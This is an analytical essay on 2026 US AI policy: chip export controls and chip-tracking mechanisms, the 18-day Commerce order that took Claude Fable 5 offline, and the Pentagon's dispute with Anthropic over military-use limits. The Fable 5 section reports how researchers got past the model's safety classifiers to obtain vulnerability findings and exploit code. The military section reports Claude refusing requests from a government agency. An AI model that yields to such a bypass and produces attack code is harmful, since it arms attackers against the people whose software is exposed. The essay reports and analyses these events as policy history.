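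Suppose, using hypothetical dates, that China would have made competitive AI chips by 2036 without export controls, and that the controls bring this forward to 2032. The United States gets ten years, from 2022 to 2032, in which China is short of chips. It loses sales during those years, and it also loses the four years from 2032 to 2036 in which Chinese buyers would still have depended on American suppliers. The case for the controls therefore depends on how far they bring the date forward. The trade would look much better if they moved it only to 2035, and it would be a poor one if they moved it to 2026.

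The evidence on timing favours the defenders of the controls. Four years in, Huawei still makes only a few per cent of what Nvidia does, and China had wanted its own industry long before 2022. The defence is weaker on consistency, because a government that wants delay should not keep changing which chips it allows. Uncertain supply gives buyers a reason to invest in substitutes even in years when they can buy American chips. Permitting the H200 and then tightening the rules again within a year may have encouraged substitution without much reducing China's access to chips.

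### Control inside the chip

Export controls don't track a chip after it leaves the seller. The Chip Security Act, the third bill in the defence package, would require exported advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* links the bill to a congressional report that found DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

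The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows periodic inspections as an alternative to an electronic mechanism. It leaves the choice to the Commerce Department and gives it a year to impose the requirement. Nuclear inspectors learned long ago why surprise inspections matter, and Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be a surprise.

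The most demanding option is a *ping*. A trusted server sends the chip a random question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer took. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. Servers in several places can narrow the area further.

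This measurement can confirm that a chip is near Singapore and therefore not in Shanghai. It would struggle to distinguish northern Vietnam from southern China, and it works only while the key stays secret. It also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia would pass every location check, and the remote-access rule addresses that separate problem.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could easily track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On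 30 November the company announced that it would require firms outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can report the chips' location. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

*Remote disabling* would need much more. In one design, the chip shuts down on command, but this fails if its owner disconnects it from the network. In another, the chip runs only while it holds a recent digital licence, so it stops if nobody renews the licence. The second design needs a clock or counter that the owner cannot reset, hardware that resists tampering, and an organisation that guards the signing keys and renews licences on time for every legitimate user. A mistake by that organisation could shut down a hospital's computers, and a thief with the keys could shut down data centres around the world. Manufacturers would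 have to build most of this into new chips, so the millions already sold would be unaffected. The Chip Security Act does not require remote disabling, though it would have the Commerce Department study further safeguards.

China reacted before anyone had built tracking or remote shutdown into the chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20 chip, citing American proposals for tracking and claims that the technology for remote shutdown was already mature. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. The Congressional Research Service suspects that Beijing may use such concerns to press for technical secrets or better chips. That may be so, but the tracking proposal was in a public bill that Chinese officials could read.

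Nvidia answered within days. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), David Reber, its chief security officer, denied that Nvidia's chips contained any of these and said they never should. He argued that a built-in kill switch is a permanent weakness that attackers would eventually find. He rejected the comparison with remote locking on phones, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. Nvidia's new tracking software does not directly contradict him, since software that reports a location cannot stop a chip. But a customer who must install it to buy the chips has not chosen it the way a phone owner chooses remote locking.

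With location checks, an American official would no longer have to take a data centre's word that its chips are still in Kuala Lumpur. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the checks would add a panopticon (surveillance) to the chokepoint (control over supply). But the data centre would have to trust more people than before, including whoever receives the reports, whoever can change the software and whoever might later order another use for it. Remote disabling would require far more trust, because a mistaken shutdown would stop the business at once, while a mistaken location report would lead to an inspection.

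Some of that trust could come from chip design. Buyers would not need to rely on a promise if they could inspect the code and if the hardware could answer a ping but could not accept a shutdown command. This would do much less to reassure Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Beijing already worries about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200 because the chips pass through American territory to incur the 25% tariff. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil may be easier to reassure, but the November rule put both countries under new licence requirements, and no chip design can assure them that Washington will not change those requirements.

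## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, applied export law to a finished AI model. It told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, that no foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

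The order lasted 18 days and ended five months ago. The two sides' agreement and the outcome of the first lawsuit are now clear. The order's effect on customers' choice of supplier will take longer to see, because many may not have had to renew a contract yet.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which according to the company can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and almost any human expert. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would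 still not reach anything dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around the classifiers. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke by phone to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

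Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. He imposed the licence requirement "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the models, since they had a list of Mythos 5's users but anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

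Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 remained more restricted. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, and in July, Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* described the model as limited to approved American institutions. Anthropic was apparently accepting a limit that Commerce no longer formally imposed.

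### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations allow the Bureau of Industry and Security to notify one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national.

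The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the concept of a *deemed export*. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats it as an export to India. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that this applies only if somebody "releases" technology or source code to the foreign person. The legality of the order therefore depends heavily on what a chatbot user receives.

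Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Commerce could have meant to control the model's weights, its answers, or any use of it. The weights fit export law best, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a rule about weights would affect only employees who handle them. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use another controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick named the two models in his letter but did not identify any such answers or items.

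The remaining possibility is that using the model is itself an export. The Bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. That advice is still on the Bureau's website. In January the House of Representatives passed the remote-access bill that the Bureau had supported, which suggests that members thought the Bureau lacked the authority to control remote access.

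Commerce might reply that a user can arguably extract some of the technology without seeing it, through *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. Distillation would also be a reason to restrict Anthropic's other models, which the order did not do.

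Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence services in a defined group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. The licence requirement applied worldwide, even to civilians in countries outside that group, such as Denmark. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about these services had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

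Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes an export lawyer's case for the controls, arguing that export law has always covered software and intangible technology and that a model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing it is meant to govern. This is a good argument for Congress to give the Bureau this power, but it is less convincing as a reading of rules that the Bureau itself had long interpreted more narrowly.

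### Why a rule about people became a worldwide switch-off

In 2023 OpenAI could respond to the Italian regulator by blocking connections from Italy. Anthropic could not comply by blocking locations, because the order restricted access by citizenship and immigration status. An American in Paris could lawfully use Fable 5, but a Canadian in Chicago could not unless she was a permanent resident of the United States. Anthropic would have had to check the status of every user, including each employee of its business customers. If, to use invented numbers, 50 million foreign nationals tried to use the model and a quick check wrongly let 1% of them through, Anthropic would have made half a million unlicensed exports, under a letter that threatened criminal penalties.

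The order took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build even a crude system for checking users. A few weeks' notice might have let it verify its business customers and keep the model available to many Americans. The list of approved organisations later did roughly the same for Mythos 5.

The rule thus also harmed Americans, whom it did not restrict. Legion, a California company that makes drafting software for lawyers, lost access to the model for both its developers in Canada and its American staff. It sued the government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. The claim of existential harm is hard to believe, because the model had been out for three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. A scientist made a more modest complaint in Ynet's *US move to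 restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*. She said that a day and a half with the model had moved her research forward considerably, and that she then lost it without warning or any timetable for its return.

Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access until 26 June. Rozenshtein had warned that excluding foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Programmers are still affected, because the classifier that Anthropic trained to satisfy the government blocks more of their harmless requests.

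### How serious was the bypass?

The government and Anthropic still describe the episode differently. The government's account comes from Lutnick's letters, the former White House adviser David Sacks, whom Rozenshtein quotes, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau. S&P Global (2026) reported Kessler's testimony to Congress in July. Anthropic's account comes from its post of 30 June and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order.

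| | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the bypass produced | Help with making a cyberweapon work (Sacks) | A few minor flaws, and one demonstration that every other model it tested could reproduce |
| Before the order | Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Sacks) | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass |
| Basis for the order | The government's own evaluation of the risk, not a phone call (Kessler) | Probably the Amazon report |
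| Why the order ended | Appropriate safeguards and promises about security (Lutnick) | A new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |

Anthropic has the better evidence about the demonstration itself. It named the models that had reproduced the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, also described them as prompts for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She may not have been a neutral witness, because she fits Axios' description of an outside expert whom Anthropic had brought in to assess the findings. Anthropic's first statement was also incomplete, since it mentioned the flaws that the model had found but not the code that exploited one of them.

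Reproducing one demonstration does not show how much else the technique might have unlocked. Only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, so a hole in them could matter more than the same hole in a weaker model's safeguards. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a claim that four days before the order, a British government tester spoke of "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass, which would unlock a range of hacking abilities. The article is unreliable, since it dates Fable 5's return two weeks too early, but progress towards a universal bypass would be compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found one. If the claim is true, the government had more reason to worry than the Amazon findings alone gave it.

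When members of Congress pressed Kessler on who had assessed the risk, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the Center considers both the company's old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. But neither Kessler nor Anthropic pointed to a published assessment, so outsiders have to take both claims on trust.

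According to Axios' *Scoop*, an official gave another reason on the first day, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. A better classifier would not strengthen those defences. The order did end within a few weeks, but outsiders cannot tell which of the two concerns the government had resolved.

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, doubts that any technical fix could be permanent and writes that people who believe in a foolproof one are deluding themselves. Anthropic also says that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible. A government that waited for perfect resistance would never lift its order, so it needs a way to decide how much risk to accept.

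Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would be more credible if somebody other than the developers did the scoring.

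### Reasons, notice and appeal

Anthropic objected to the procedure but did not dispute that a government should be able to block dangerous models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay calling for such a power, to be used after a third party's assessment and with protection against political favouritism.

Lutnick gave Anthropic legal citations but no facts. The government did not publish his letter, and Bloomberg made it public on 16 June. According to Mondaq, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the official journal of federal rules. Even Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government measures, cites Anthropic's posts for the order's start and end.

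Anthropic's only notice was a series of tense phone calls within about a day. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading. If Anthropic did refuse an urgent request to withdraw a dangerous product, it could not reasonably expect weeks of warning. It could still expect to see the evidence, but it says it had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

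On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, whether it had tested other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology to control.

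Kessler told the House in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters do not require such a review. His answer covers only half of the legal basis. Lutnick had also cited the Act's provision on emerging technologies, the provision the four members had asked about.

No court ruled on the order. Anthropic negotiated, and Legion dropped its suit after the order ended, as Sawicki reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). By contrast, the Italian regulator's fine against OpenAI stood long enough for a judge to annul it. An 18-day order can have its full effect and end before a judge decides whether it was lawful, which leaves the government free to claim the same power again.

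Some evidence also suggested that the government had singled Anthropic out. The company had already fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth greeted the order as further proof that he had been right to drop it as a supplier. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Two weeks later, however, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which suggests that it was worried about the technology and not only about Anthropic. The government threatened only Anthropic with prosecution, but by its account Anthropic had already refused a request.

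More than a hundred security professionals, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked for the order's withdrawal in an open letter. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports their argument that checking code for flaws is defensive work and that other models could already do it, including a Chinese one that anyone can download. They wanted restrictions to be based on scientific evidence, decided democratically, and enforced fairly and transparently.

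Some of the signatories' colleagues were unimpressed. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. These are fair objections to what the signatories said about the danger, but they do not apply to the request for a better procedure.

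### A voluntary route with a threat behind it

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their models to the government. Under its voluntary framework, a developer can give officials access up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It gave national security and cybersecurity officials 60 days to devise classified tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

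Kessler told Congress that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. Compliance would then be quasi-voluntary in Levi's sense if developers also trusted the government to keep its side of the bargain. They had little reason to, because the government had disclaimed licensing and then imposed it within two weeks.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to let government testers examine its most advanced models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and share its reports on hackers before publishing them, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continues nearly two years of cooperation. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that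 Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

The dispute began with one bypass of one model and ended with commitments about models that do not exist yet. Anthropic agreed to this expansion, and on Beetham's account such agreement confers legitimacy. But the company had little freedom to refuse, because its newest product was offline and it had filed for a stock market listing on 1 June.

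On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without an order. The company said it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Ghaffary and Eastland report that the administration approved them, which would give the government much more control. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" towards wider access within weeks and said that such reviews were not sustainable. It still had good reason to cooperate, since Anthropic's models had been restricted for two weeks.

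### Allies and customers

President Emmanuel Macron of France raised the order over lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit in June. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. CEPA, a think tank, also describes European anger at the order. Withdrawing it seems not to have fully repaired the damage. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from Chatham House, calls American policy volatile and says it undercuts global safety.

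Business customers had a similar worry. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, who expects these customers to see the same risk in future models from OpenAI and Google. Reinsch has already seen strict American controls on night vision equipment, satellites and encryption push buyers towards other suppliers.

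There is no good evidence yet that the order led customers to switch to other models. According to Mondaq, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Substitutes were therefore popular, but there is no comparable figure from before June to show whether the order increased their use. OpenRouter's customers also find it easy to switch models. The lack of a visible shift after an 18-day order is consistent with the prediction that people look for substitutes when they expect a restriction to last, but it is weak evidence for it.

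The order may have had more effect on how customers judge the risk of another one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm would lose $100,000 if its model went offline without warning, and that keeping a second supplier ready costs $20,000 a year. The second supplier is worth paying for if the firm thinks the chance of a shutdown in a given year is above 20%. If Chorzempa is right, a second American supplier offers limited protection. The US government cannot switch off a Chinese model that a firm has downloaded, although Mondaq warns that American export rules can also cause trouble for companies that use Chinese models.

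### The power since June

The Bureau's November regulation on rented computing power deals with chips and data centres, sets no rules for AI models, and deletes the old diffusion rule's control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The Bureau did keep the private letter as a method, and National Law Review notes that it can extend the new data-centre restriction by notifying individual companies.

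Mayer Brown had proposed a more predictable approach, in which the Bureau could publish the technical features that make a model worrying and place such models in a temporary category on its control list. Every developer would then know where the limit was. Kessler seemed unenthusiastic about writing more rules, and told the House he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

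In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate models and for remedies in proportion to the problem. The classifier that resolved the dispute was such a remedy because it blocked one technique and left the rest of the model running. Anthropic had it ready in less than three weeks. If officials had asked for it with a deadline and kept the licence requirement in reserve, most users might not have noticed anything.

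Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Bureau has used the power against another model since June. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it. A developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the government could restrict a model and tell customers only that the product had changed.

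## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

By the time the June order arrived, Anthropic had already been in court with the government for three months over its own restrictions on the government's use of Claude. The company had supplied Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 but prohibited two uses, and the Pentagon no longer accepted those limits.

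The condition held for about two years. The Pentagon has now excluded Anthropic for nine months, during which two courts have reached opposite results and a rival has stepped in. It is too early to tell how well the Pentagon manages without Claude, or whether other suppliers will keep limits of their own.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its ordinary ones. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The latter covers weapons that kill without human oversight.

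Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each limit. He thought that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that a mistake could have serious consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The limits caused no recorded trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

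### How the talks failed

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

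Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If they proposed this, it was a bad proposal, because a commander may have only minutes to act. CNA's *Anthropic's case against the government* reports the Pentagon's claim that tensions rose after a raid in Venezuela, when an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, a defence software company, whether the operation had used Claude. The California court described what appears to be the same episode and found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

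Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

That month, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. By their own accounts, the two sides hardly disagreed about what the military should do at present, but they disagreed about who could rule out these uses.

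### Which ban is still in force

On 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March he signed formal decisions under two separate laws, and the department's chief information officer soon gave it 180 days to remove Claude. WFTV's *Anthropic sues Trump administration seeking to undo 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the designation was the first known use of the label against an American company.

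Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's instruction, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the two designations. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In practice, as MeriTalk explained that month, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

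Each court later confirmed its first view. Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The two courts ruled under different laws, so reports that a court struck down the designation and reports that a court upheld it are both right.

| Government action | Legal basis | Whom it affected | Position in December 2026 |
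| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's instruction, 27 February | The president's own authority | All federal agencies | California court barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors, 27 February | None, as the government conceded | Every military contractor, even for civilian work | California court found it unlawful |
| First designation, 3 March | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | California court found it unlawful |
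| Second designation, 3 March | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Pentagon systems, and contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force, upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

Neither result is necessarily final. The government appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

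### Why the courts disagreed

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that Congress aimed it at covert acts and that a supplier that openly insists on its terms is not an adversary. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on procurement security, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

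Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. Michael's four-page risk memo was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The Pentagon's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". He was unlikely to write that if he sincerely believed the company might sabotage American weapons.

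The D.C. Circuit rejected the free speech claim and asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The refusal is weak evidence, since Lin writes of what seems to be the same incident that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

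Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly is not a supply chain risk under this law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority's reading fits the words "any person" better than Henderson's does, but the Pentagon could use the same reasoning to exclude almost any AI developer, since developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

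### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

Much of the government's case treated contractual limits and technical controls as the same thing. A contractual limit is a promise by the customer. If a Pentagon analyst had used Claude to monitor Americans in bulk, Anthropic's terms would not have stopped her, and Anthropic would probably never have known. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once it has handed it over. It was able to switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June because that model was under its control.

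A built-in limit works without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, and its commercial service also has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The government version, Claude Gov, had only a monitor that recorded risk scores. Anthropic could not read the scores, and they could not affect the model's behaviour. A customer who dislikes a trained refusal has to ask the developer for a different model, as the disease control agency in effect did.

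On 17 March, Michael first warned the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The worry about updates is still serious. Nobody can fully inspect what a developer has trained into a model, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. But deleting two clauses from the contract would not have removed that risk. The Pentagon and its contractors already test each new model before using it, and they would need to do the same for any supplier's model.

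The two clauses therefore depended almost entirely on the Pentagon's willingness to honor them. The Pentagon may have wanted them removed because its lawyers and contractors would have obeyed them, or because Hegseth objected to letting a vendor restrict the department. He had told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

### Who gave each side its authority

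The government's main argument is that democratic institutions should set military policy. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that limit what those forces may do. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department. If a company could decide which lawful operations its software supports, it would be making military policy without answering to anyone for the result.

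The second argument is that an officer who plans around a tool needs to know it will work. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. Writing for a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier taking the work while reserving control over lawful uses.

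The government has a much better claim than Anthropic to decide how the military fights, because voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and judges can overturn an unlawful order. That claim gives the government the right to choose its suppliers, which Lin never questioned, but not the right to ruin a supplier that says no. Congress gave Hegseth his powers to exclude suppliers and attached conditions to them, and he had no power to forbid contractors from using Claude in their civilian work.

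Elections are also a weak check on secret programmes, because voters cannot punish officials for surveillance they don't know about. An outside limit would be most useful for such programmes, but Anthropic's contract could not have provided one, since the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude either.

Anthropic's authority comes from owning the product and from the Pentagon's agreement to its terms. Americans cannot vote Amodei out, but the Pentagon could end his influence over it by buying from another company, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch. That gives Anthropic enough authority to decide what it sells, but it would not be enough if the Pentagon had no other supplier, because a condition of sale would then work as a veto. Anthropic was for a time close to being the only supplier, as the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks.

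The company's other argument is that it knows where Claude is unreliable. This is a stronger argument for limits on weapons than for limits on surveillance. A developer that has watched its model fail in testing has good reason to keep it away from lethal decisions, though the Pentagon can run tests too, and the argument will weaken if the models become reliable. Amodei's objection to surveillance is mostly that the law is out of date. He may be right, but knowing Claude gives him no special standing to settle that question, which belongs to Congress. He can still refuse to take part until Congress settles it.

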